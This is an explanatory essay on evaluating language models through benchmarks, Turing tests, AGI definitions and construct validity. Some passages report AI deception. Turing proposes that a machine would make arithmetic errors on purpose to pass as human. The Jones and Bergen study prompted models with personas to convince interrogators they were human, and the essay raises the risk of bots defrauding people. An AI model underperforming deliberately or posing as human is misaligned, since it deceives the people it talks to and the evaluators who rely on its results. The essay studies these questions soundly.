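# Judging language models by harder and harder tests without deciding whether they are intelligent

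## What it means to judge a language model by its performance

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answers human raters prefer. The term now covers more than text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for large models that also handle computer code, images or commands to other software. The paper defines an agent as such a model plus a "harness", the code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps it running until it finishes a task.

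Researchers usually judge a language model by giving it tasks they know how to mark, counting its successes, and comparing the results with those of other models on the same tasks. When the best models get nearly everything right, researchers write harder tasks. They want to measure the model's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, such as a given set of instructions, tools, and number of attempts. One brilliant or foolish reply is little evidence of capability, since the same model may reply differently next time.

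### From one item to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare models. Nguyen (2026) explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can test a model on every input it will meet, so a sample has to stand in for the rest. Each question or task in the sample is called an item. The answer key is the list of answers, or the automatic check, used to decide whether an item counts as solved. It may be a single number for an arithmetic problem, or a set of tests that the model's code has to pass for a programming task. A metric, most often the percentage of items solved, summarizes the results in one number, and a public leaderboard ranks the models by that number.

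In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list much the same parts and add a standard set of training data from which every competitor learns the task. Benchmarks for language models often omit this training set because the model has already been trained on other data.

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto and his colleagues developed a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Eisenstein quotes one item from it in *A test of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 article in *Nature*: "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't available." The question is who was not available. Grammar allows either man, but a reader picks George because the person being called is the one who may be out. Replacing "available" with "successful" changes the answer to Paul.

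To run the item, a tester writes a prompt that contains the sentence, the question and an instruction to reply with one name only. A scoring program removes spaces and punctuation from the model's reply and compares what remains with the key, "George". A match gets 1 and anything else gets 0. A crude program will give 0 to a correct answer inside a polite sentence, so the tester has to decide beforehand how the program finds the name in a longer reply. Because the program doesn't check how the model arrived at the name, a lucky guess gets the same 1 as good reasoning. With two names to choose from, guesses are right about half the time.

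Suppose the benchmark has 200 such items and the model solves 170 of them. Its score is 170 divided by 200, or 85%. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same calculation in terms of errors:

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, and yᵢ is the answer in the key. The rule ℓ gives 0 when the two match and 1 when they do not. The sum counts the mistakes, 30 here, and dividing by 200 gives an error of 0.15. Accuracy is 1 minus the error, or 0.85. Since guessing alone would get about 50% of the items right, the informative part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%, and 85% on this test is less impressive than 85% on a test where guessing would get almost nothing right.

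Strictly, the 85% describes only those 200 items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for it to also estimate how the model would do on new items of the same kind: the model has not learned from the test items, and there are many items, drawn independently from one population of questions. A broader claim, such as "this model has common sense", needs further assumptions that careful averaging cannot provide.

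### How the practice arose

The founders of artificial intelligence did not work this way. John McCarthy coined the name in the proposal for a 1956 workshop. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It was meant to raise money and, as Nguyen notes, did not define intelligence. Koch and Peterson write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that for the next three decades rival camps pursued their own theories of how to make a machine think, without ever converging, and the field relied on peer review and slowly formed consensus to sort good work from bad.

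Meanwhile, they made large promises. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave laboratories grants worth millions of dollars, often without asking for a timeline. The government asked John Pierce of Bell Labs to review research on machine translation, and he disliked much of what he saw. His review helped shut down most American work in the field for decades, and funding for AI in general shrank in the 1970s.

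Researchers in character recognition had already found a better way to settle arguments, which was to test a method on samples its inventors had not chosen. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how laboratories around 1960 were each testing their programs for reading handwritten characters on their own samples. At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then re-ran a method whose inventors, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported 78.4% accuracy. On the new characters, its accuracy was 19.6%. Since only the handwriting had changed, the drop suggests that a method's score on its inventors' own samples is a poor guide to how well it reads other handwriting.

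Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage. Bledsoe used the same data to train a program on the characters of 40 writers and test it on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training data and test data. A program that has merely stored its training characters will do well on those and badly on a stranger's handwriting, so only a test on the ten unseen writers can show that it has memorized them.

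Benchmarks then "hibernated throughout the 1970s", according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, and came back in the late 1980s, when DARPA needed to know whether the research it funded was producing anything. Orr and Kang date the return to 1986 and to a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also credits Fred Jelinek, who worked on speech recognition at IBM, with a large part. DARPA adopted a scheme known as the Common Task Framework. As the statistician Donoho describes it, everyone receives the same public training data and competes to build the best prediction rule from it. A referee keeps the test data locked away, runs each submitted rule on it and reports the score automatically. For DARPA, the referee was usually the government's standards institute (now NIST).

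The tasks were concrete, such as transcribing speech or translating a document. IBM's translation group used Canadian government records that existed in both English and French. Researchers could count translation errors without agreeing on what it means to know French.

At first, researchers complained that the arrangement's constant tests felt like "being in first grade again", and some government agencies doubted that measuring a technology they considered hopeless would improve it. The arrangement worked anyway. Funders no longer had to take a laboratory's word for its progress, and laboratories began testing their own systems as often as every hour. The linguist Mark Liberman, whose account Donoho follows, concluded from this experience that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data.

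Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call benchmarking a "pragmatic alternative" to resolving the old debates about the nature of intelligence. They also note that benchmarks can draw a field away from a method that later succeeds. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks, the technique behind today's language models, scored worse on benchmarks than support vector machines, and the field turned its attention to the latter. The scores accurately measured what each method could do with the computers and data of the time, but researchers who took them as a forecast were wrong. Koch and Peterson complain more broadly that a field that rewards accuracy on test sets neglects whatever the sets leave out, such as whether anyone can explain how a system works. Both objections concern where a field should direct its effort, and neither is a reason to distrust a score as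 a record of what a system did.

Under the Common Task Framework, a competitor built a system for one task from data that the organisers supplied, and the referee could vouch that no system had been exposed to the test items. A present-day language model takes hundreds of different tests after training on a large share of the internet, where many of the test items also appear. Scoring works the same way, but whoever runs a test now has to establish that the model was not trained on its items.

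### MNIST, a test that ran out

The best-known small benchmark is MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998. Each item is a small grey image of one digit, and the task is to identify the digit. The key holds the right answers, and the metric is accuracy. For some years researchers tried out new techniques on MNIST and used differences in score to judge which were better.

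Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images. A new program that halved the errors would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the test has almost no room left to show that one method is better than another. Specialists call this saturation, and researchers regard MNIST as "solved". Even fairly simple programs now beat people at it, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), and harder image collections such as ImageNet and COCO have replaced it. The 2025 paper argues more generally that common tasks are temporary by nature.

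The word "solved" applies only to the test. A program with a near-perfect MNIST score can read isolated digits in small, tidy images, but the score doesn't show whether it could read a doctor's prescription or find a cat in a photograph. Even after the move to ImageNet, MNIST scores remain good evidence about digit reading, though they no longer separate one good program from another.

Language tests have followed the same pattern, but faster. In 2018 Samuel Bowman of New York University and colleagues built GLUE, a set of language tests that included the Winograd challenge. Systems soon passed the human score, so the researchers built a harder version, SuperGLUE, and some systems quickly passed the human score on that too. Lotfi and colleagues write that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by the middle of 2026.

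### The words left open

None of this required anyone to decide whether a machine was intelligent, and people who argue about that often mean different things. Some disagree about which abilities count towards intelligence and how much, including learning, planning, reasoning and achieving a lot with few resources. Nguyen cites a collection of about 70 definitions, and contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who holds that today's language models are intelligent, with LeCun, who has ranked current systems below a household cat. Others argue about whether a system understands, which depends on whether understanding consists in competent behaviour, the right kind of internal organisation, or a connection between words and the world through perception and action. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system that can handle a broad range of problems, unlike one that only plays chess or predicts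 the shapes of proteins. People disagree about whether breadth is enough or whether the system must also reason, abstract and understand.

A case from 2023 shows that a single performance does little to end such arguments. Sébastien Bubeck and his team at Microsoft had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write code that drew a unicorn. They altered the code heavily, deleted the horn, and asked the model to fix the drawing. It found the head in the altered code and added a horn in the right place. Bubeck told Eisenstein that this was "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied that nobody could reproduce the team's experiments, since it was unclear exactly which version of the model they had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Her objection is stronger as a point about measurement. The drawing had no answer key and no result from a second model to compare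 it with, and other researchers could not repeat the test. Alan Turing's imitation game has a similar weakness because its result depends on the judge, who converses with a hidden partner and has to say whether it is a machine.

Evaluators can measure which problems a language model solves without deciding whether broad words like "intelligent" apply to it. An evaluator chooses a task precise enough to mark, runs the model on many items under conditions that others can repeat, and reports the share it solved, along with the kind of problem, the tools the model had and the number of attempts it was allowed. People who disagree about whether the model is intelligent can accept the same result. If the best models solve nearly all the items, the evaluator looks for a task at which they fail.

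The value of such reports depends on three questions. The first is whether the tests measure what their makers say they measure, which researchers call construct validity. Gary Marcus of New York University told Eisenstein that a reliable test is easy to make and a valid one very hard. A test can give the same score every time and still measure something else. The second is whether tests can stay hard enough. Bowman recalls that in the GLUE years models reached human level about as fast as his group could write new tests. The third is whether even great success shows anything about understanding. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University doubted that she would speak of "knowing" or "understanding" in a system that does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%. That system would score 80% on a benchmark, the same as a system that made only ordinary mistakes 20% of the time.

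## Choosing a question that a test can answer

The best-known case for changing the question is Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing opens with "Can machines think?" and drops the question within a paragraph. To answer it, he would first have had to define "machine" and "think". If he defined them by ordinary usage, the answer would depend on how most people use the words, and he would have to find it by opinion poll. He thought this absurd, so he described a game and asked how well a machine could play it.

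### The imitation game

In Turing's game, a man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, can ask them anything, and must then say which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but this helps little because the man can also claim to be the woman. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Anyone with a suitable machine could find out by playing many rounds and counting the wrong answers.

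Typing hides the players' voices and bodies while still allowing questions on almost any subject people can write about. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, but the right answer is 105,721. Turing does not mention the error, but he later explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

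Turing's imitation game rewards resemblance to a person, but a machine very unlike a person might still do something that deserves to be called thinking. Turing called this objection "a very strong one". His only reply was that it need not trouble anybody if a machine can play the game well. Winning therefore counts in a machine's favour, but losing shows little because a capable machine may simply be bad at pretending to be a person.

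Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he thought that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Either forecast could come true without the other, since the second is about how people use words rather than how well machines score on the test.

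Turing then answered nine objections. Two hardly concern machines. One holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and the other that thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in. He replied that the first limits God's freedom to give a soul to an elephant, and suggested that people who raise the second need consolation more than refutation. He added that people who hold these views would probably take no interest in any criterion. The last objection listed in *Notes on Computing Machinery and Intelligence* concerns extra-sensory perception.

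Most of the other objections are that machines have some limit that people lack. Results in mathematical logic, one of them Turing's own, show that for any computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing accepted this but pointed out that nobody had proved people free of such limits. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because a person can know the rules a machine follows without having worked out their consequences. Another objection was that nerves vary smoothly while computers move in steps. Turing answered that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. For example, if asked for the value of π, a digital computer could imitate an imprecise analogue machine by picking at random among values near 3.14. A further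 objection was that no rulebook covers everything a person should do, even at traffic lights. Turing agreed, but denied that people are therefore exempt from the laws of nature.

The objection that has lasted best came from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that this standard, taken strictly, makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to check is to be that person. In practice, people assume that others think, and examiners use oral examinations to tell a student who understands from one who has learned the words "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine explaining that it chose "a summer's day" over "a spring day" because the second would not scan. He guessed that most people who raised Jefferson's objection would sooner accept the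 test than doubt that other people think. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block later argued that one can reject the test without doubting other minds.

### Language models play the game

Jones and Bergen (2026; results first released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. An interrogator exchanged messages on a split screen with two "witnesses", one a person and one a machine, for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The final count was 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

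The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The language models received a short prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator they were human and some background, such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received a longer prompt that also gave them the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

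| Machine | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

If interrogators could not tell a machine from a person, the machine would win half its games, so Jones and Bergen took 50% as the pass mark. With its persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than that, meaning interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual person. LLaMa scored 45% among undergraduates, which was not significantly below the mark, and Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass. This is weaker evidence, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference. They included ELIZA partly to guard against this problem. Both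 groups of interrogators reliably told it from a person, so the games could expose a poor imitator.

Whether a system passes depends a good deal on the pass mark. Under Turing's 30% mark, GPT-4.5 would have passed overall even without its persona, and ELIZA, playing against Prolific workers, would have missed by less than three percentage points.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and 15-minute conversations. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Machines also passed in the longer games, according to UC San Diego's press release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

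None of this produced agreement that the machines were intelligent, and Bergen, one of the two experimenters, did not claim they were. In the release, he says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and that the models won by making humanlike mistakes. The transcripts support him. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they cited the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation far more often than anything the witness knew. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one writer would not yet say that AI had passed. People kept arguing about the word "think" even when they had a result they could accept, although Turing had hoped that the game would let them stop.

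The game can be useful without people in it. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had language models imitate each other. Model B converses with a partner that is, with equal probability, either another copy of B or a different model, A, with instructions to imitate B. Then B guesses which. They write

A ≥ B if Pr[B guesses correctly] ≤ ½ + ε

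where ½ is the success rate of blind guessing and ε is a small margin. In words, A ranks at least as high as B if B can hardly tell A's imitation from the real thing. They ran this among nine models and combined the outcomes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. The resulting order agreed with the order on standard benchmarks, although the game has no fixed items and no answer key beyond the identity of the partner.

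The agreement is encouraging, but how well a model imitates another can still differ from how capable it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a model B that has a password stored in its settings and prompts its partner for it. However capable model A is, it will fail unless it has had a chance to interact with B beforehand. Reading the ranking as an order of ability assumes that nothing like the password affects the results, and a model's habits of style could have much the same effect.

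### What evaluators gain by leaving the label aside

A question that a test can answer lets people with incompatible definitions of thinking check the same result. Jones and Bergen put their transcripts online, so someone who believes thinking requires feeling and someone who believes good conversation is enough can both count GPT-4.5's 185 wins in 254 games. But the two can agree only on the result of the test as described. The claim "GPT-4.5 passes for human 73% of the time" leaves out the persona the model was given, and without that persona the figure is 36%.

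Questions that a test can answer are also useful for making decisions. Jones warns in UC San Diego's release that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human, and Bergen mentions bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers. A bank worried about such fraud needs to know how often a model passes for a customer, and how that depends on the length of the conversation and the amount of help from the fraudster. The bank would need the same precautions even if the model had no thoughts. Much the same is true of a firm choosing a model to translate its contracts, or a laboratory deciding whether a model is too good at breaking into computers to release.

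The labels also change meaning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls artificial general intelligence "a constantly moving goalpost", because the criteria shift as machines master tasks once thought to need human intellect. Turing saw one cause of this. Critics of his day liked to name things they said no machine would ever do, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought a machine that did one of these things would not impress them much, because they would look at its method, find it mechanical, and consider it "rather base".

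Changing the criteria for intelligence can be an honest response to evidence. Someone may believe that only an intelligent being could hold a conversation, watch a machine do it by playing an introverted young person who likes slang, and conclude that conversation was a poor sign of intelligence. But changing the criteria makes the label "intelligent" useless for tracking progress, because a system that met last year's criteria may not meet this year's. A score of 36% on a described test doesn't change when people revise their opinion of the test.

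### How capable a system is, and whether it works like a mind

Arguments about intelligence often confuse two questions that need different evidence. The engineering question is how much a system can do and whether a larger version could do more. The question for cognitive science is whether people think and speak the way the system does. A very capable system may still be a poor theory of human thought, just as an aeroplane flies faster than any bird but doesn't explain how birds fly.

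Different questions about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can have very different answers. It was trained on about half a trillion words, the equivalent of some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk quite well after about three years. This difference matters to someone who wants to summarise reports only because it affects the cost. But it is also strong evidence that children don't learn language as GPT-3 did, and would be even if GPT-3's summaries were flawless.

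Engineers and psychologists also interpret a wrong answer differently. An engineer treats a failure of common sense as something to fix, and the next model may well get it right. For a psychologist, the same failure is evidence that the system lacks the mechanism people use, and a later success after far more training would not simply cancel that evidence. Psychologists therefore look at things that most benchmarks leave out, such as which mistakes the system makes, the order in which it learns skills, and how much experience it needs. Some people wrongly infer from a high score that a model must think as they do, while others wrongly infer from its strange inner workings that the score can't reflect real ability. The imitation game adds to this confusion because it measures how closely a machine resembles a person in conversation, but many people read the result as a measure of ability.

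Before writing any items, an evaluator has to decide which of the two questions the test is meant to answer. Harder tasks help mainly with the first question.

### Disputed words come back

A weakness of this approach is that an evaluator can avoid calling a model "intelligent" but then report that it "reasons well", which replaces one disputed word with another. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, count five abilities as reasoning: deduction, induction, planning, adapting to unstated rules, and working out what other people believe. A critic could call the last a social skill, or insist that a model that has read millions of worked deductions is recalling rather than reasoning. The dispute over GPT-4's unicorn was also about what counts as reasoning.

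The usual reply is that a report can avoid the word "reason" by asking a narrower question. Instead of "Can the model reason?", it can ask what share of 200 newly written logic puzzles the model solves, when each puzzle has five to ten statements and the model gets one attempt at each and no tools. Readers can accept the answer without a theory of reasoning.

It is useful to describe the task a model was tested on, such as solving logic puzzles, instead of saying that the test measures "reasoning". But hardly anybody cares about logic puzzles for their own sake. People set them because they hope the results will carry over to legal arguments or medical diagnoses. Anyone who concludes that they do is again making a claim about "reasoning", meaning whatever the puzzles and the diagnoses have in common, and needs evidence that they do have it in common. Describing the task separates the undisputed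 result on the puzzles from the broader claim, which still needs that evidence.

### A contract that turned on the word

Sometimes who gets what depends on the label itself, and then no list of task scores is enough. For some years, for example, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that their agreement long provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would need to know how much work is "most", which humans the systems must outperform, and how autonomous is "highly". The earlier contract dealt with this by letting one of the parties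 decide. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, and that a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete test, which Willison quotes. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could come close to checking this, although "able to generate" leaves room for argument about profits that nobody has yet made. But the test answers a different question from the one in the charter, and it doesn't work as a test of general intelligence. A narrow product with enough paying customers could pass it, while a machine that outdid every living scientist would fail if its owners gave its work away.

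That October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel gave its verdict or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement doesn't specify a test for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

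Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft, and the announcement does not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI condition is gone, and Willison reads it the same way.

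The objection is partly right, because while the clause was in force, whether a system counted as AGI had consequences that no benchmark score could settle. Yet the two companies, which had strong reasons to want a workable definition, tried relying on a board's decision, a sum of money and a panel, and ended up using calendar dates. If a contract or law does need such a term, its drafters can define their own criterion, and an evaluator can test whether a system meets it. The parties can use the result to work out where they stand, but it won't show whether the system is intelligent.

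### Attempts to settle the label

A deeper objection is that if nobody knows what intelligence is, nobody can say that logic puzzles belong in the test and juggling does not. Benchmarks chosen without a theory may measure whatever was easy to mark. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) notes that researchers have argued about "general intelligence" in machines largely without reference to the literature on testing people, where the term already has a definition. Psychologists use it for a factor they call *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

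Hendrycks and colleagues use that literature to try to fill the gap. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To specify those abilities, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together across many people. From it they derive ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and give each a weight of 10%. They divide each into narrower abilities, with sample tasks that anyone can give an AI by hand. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100% and counts as AGI.

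GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's abilities were very uneven, in a way that hardly any person's are. It earned all ten points for mathematics, all ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, and none for storing new long-term memories.

GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on the choice to weight the abilities equally. Suppose a publisher cares only about knowledge, literacy and mathematics. On those three, GPT-5 has 29 points out of 30, or 97%. Someone who wants an assistant that remembers last month's conversations might use the same results but count only working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval, where it has 8 out of 30, or 27%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is reasonable for a general intelligence, but the choice does not follow from any experiment. *Definitional alignment before capability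 alignment* (2026) similarly argues that although the theory of human abilities arose independently of AI, the decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result did not, and that whoever makes those decisions ought to disclose them.

The same paper questions whether a test that measures memory or reasoning in people measures the same property in a machine. Decades of research on human test takers cannot answer that, because the theory's groupings are based on how people differ from one another. The paper also notes that the definition does not specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. GPT-4.5's two win rates in the imitation game show how much can depend on the prompt.

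A theory of intelligence can help an evaluator choose tasks, but rival theories lead to different choices. A test of general knowledge would be of little use to François Chollet, for example, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. An evaluator with a definite purpose can avoid this problem. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can collect past cases, have doctors mark the model's drafts, and leave out abilities the work doesn't require. But it cannot call the result a measure of general ability. The critic is right that anyone making a claim that broad needs an account of which abilities count.

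Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that human-level intelligence is already here. Only months earlier, Hendrycks and his colleagues had put the best model they tested a little over halfway to that level. Newer models might explain some of the difference. But even if the two groups agreed on every score, they could still disagree about whether a system that can't form lasting memories lacks part of general intelligence or is merely unlike a person.

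Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the answer would be very useful. They argue that AGI is not a milestone, because there is no threshold of capability at which large effects on the world suddenly follow. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose a definition of AGI, give this view some support. They state that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy, since it measures cognitive abilities and leaves out specialised know-how with economic value. A ministry that wanted to know how many translators will lose their jobs would learn very little if a model's score rose from 57% to 100%. It would have to find out how well the model translates, what that costs, and whether the translators' clients are willing to use it.

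## Stating what the score is evidence of

A tester can observe height directly but has to infer reasoning or knowledge of science from test performance. Psychologists call such inferred attributes constructs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the inference from performance to attribute.

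A test score can be used to make a prediction without stating what the score is evidence of. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no such link.) Someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs nothing more. If a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, a critic can reply that it measures ambition, since ambitious students also mind failing. The psychologist then needs other evidence. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If X measured ambition, it should correlate at least somewhat with career aims.

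### Three accounts of validity

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three views of what the psychologist has to show, as guides to testing language models.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these relations a nomological network. People show reasoning, for example, when they continue number series or solve syllogisms. Their reasoning is related to their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but only weakly to their emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit this pattern. Someone testing language models would have to write down the network first, then also test the same models' memory and emotional intelligence.

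Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane held that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score. An exam result may support the conclusion that a candidate knows the standard drug doses but not that they can run a ward at night. The tester therefore has to state the conclusion, then list and defend everything it depends on. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the score as part of validity. Freiesleben complains that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it, and that it does little to help define reasoning.

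In Denny Borsboom's account, which is the strictest, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Thermometers meet this standard because heat makes mercury expand. For a language model, the tester would have to find something inside the model that is its reasoning and show that it produces the score. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but nothing as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to conclude that nobody should speak of measuring reasoning in models, because people use such words to describe and predict what models do, and the words can be useful for that whether or not reasoning is a part of the machine.

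Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account because it requires testers to say what "reasoning" means but not to prove first that it exists inside the model. Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Two tests may correlate because both reward following instructions carefully. Freiesleben grants that a good fit with the network doesn't prove a cause, but answers that a real cause would produce correlations. This makes correlations more useful for rejecting claims than for confirming them. If reasoning scores didn't correlate with the abilities they should, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that they measure reasoning, but the expected correlations could still have another cause.

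Testers can use more than one of these accounts. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. A tester can therefore use Kane's account to get from the score to the conclusion, and Cronbach and Meehl's when the conclusion includes a word like "reasons".

### From 90% to "reasons"

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's method to benchmarks in four steps. The tester defines the conclusion, states the conditions under which it would follow, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In symbols:

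M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the added assumptions, and I for the inference. A more ambitious inference needs more assumptions.

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 graduate-level science questions right, or 90%. Each question has four answer options, so guessing would get about 25%.

The least ambitious conclusion is that the model would get about 90% of further questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this generalisation. It holds if the model hasn't trained on the questions and there are enough of them, drawn independently from one population. If the 200 questions are really 20 passages with ten questions each, a model that misreads one passage may lose ten marks at once, so the evidence is thinner than it looks. With 200 independent questions, the standard error is

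√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly four points either way. A tester who has checked when the questions were written and how their authors chose them can say that the model would get between 86% and 94% of such questions.

To say that the model "knows science", the tester has to assume that it would do about as well on science tests with other topics, formats and marking. Experience with image recognition makes this doubtful. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the best error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the same procedure, models' accuracy dropped by about 11 to 14 percentage points, although their ranking stayed the same. A similar drop would take the science score from 90% to below 80%. The claim that this model beats another would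 probably hold up better than the 90% score.

The tester also has to assume that the questions cover what people mean by knowing science and that the marking rewards it. Marking rules can produce odd results. The ImageNet challenge gave full marks if the right label was among a program's five guesses, so for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct, while a list that included two other kinds of schnauzer but not the miniature was marked wrong. In the science test, the model only has to recognise a correct answer, whereas a scientist must often produce one, and no question requires designing an experiment. A narrower conclusion might be that the model recognises correct answers to graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology more often than its rivals do.

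To conclude that the model reasons, the tester needs a theory of what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities, plus questions that represent what the theory covers. A student can answer a question about reaction rates by working it out or by remembering a solved example, and gets the same mark either way. So the tester must assume that memory alone would not have been enough. Newly written problems that resemble nothing in the textbooks would be some evidence for this. It would also be evidence if, across many models, scores on the science questions correlated strongly with scores on logic puzzles that involve no science, and less strongly with scores on a geography quiz.

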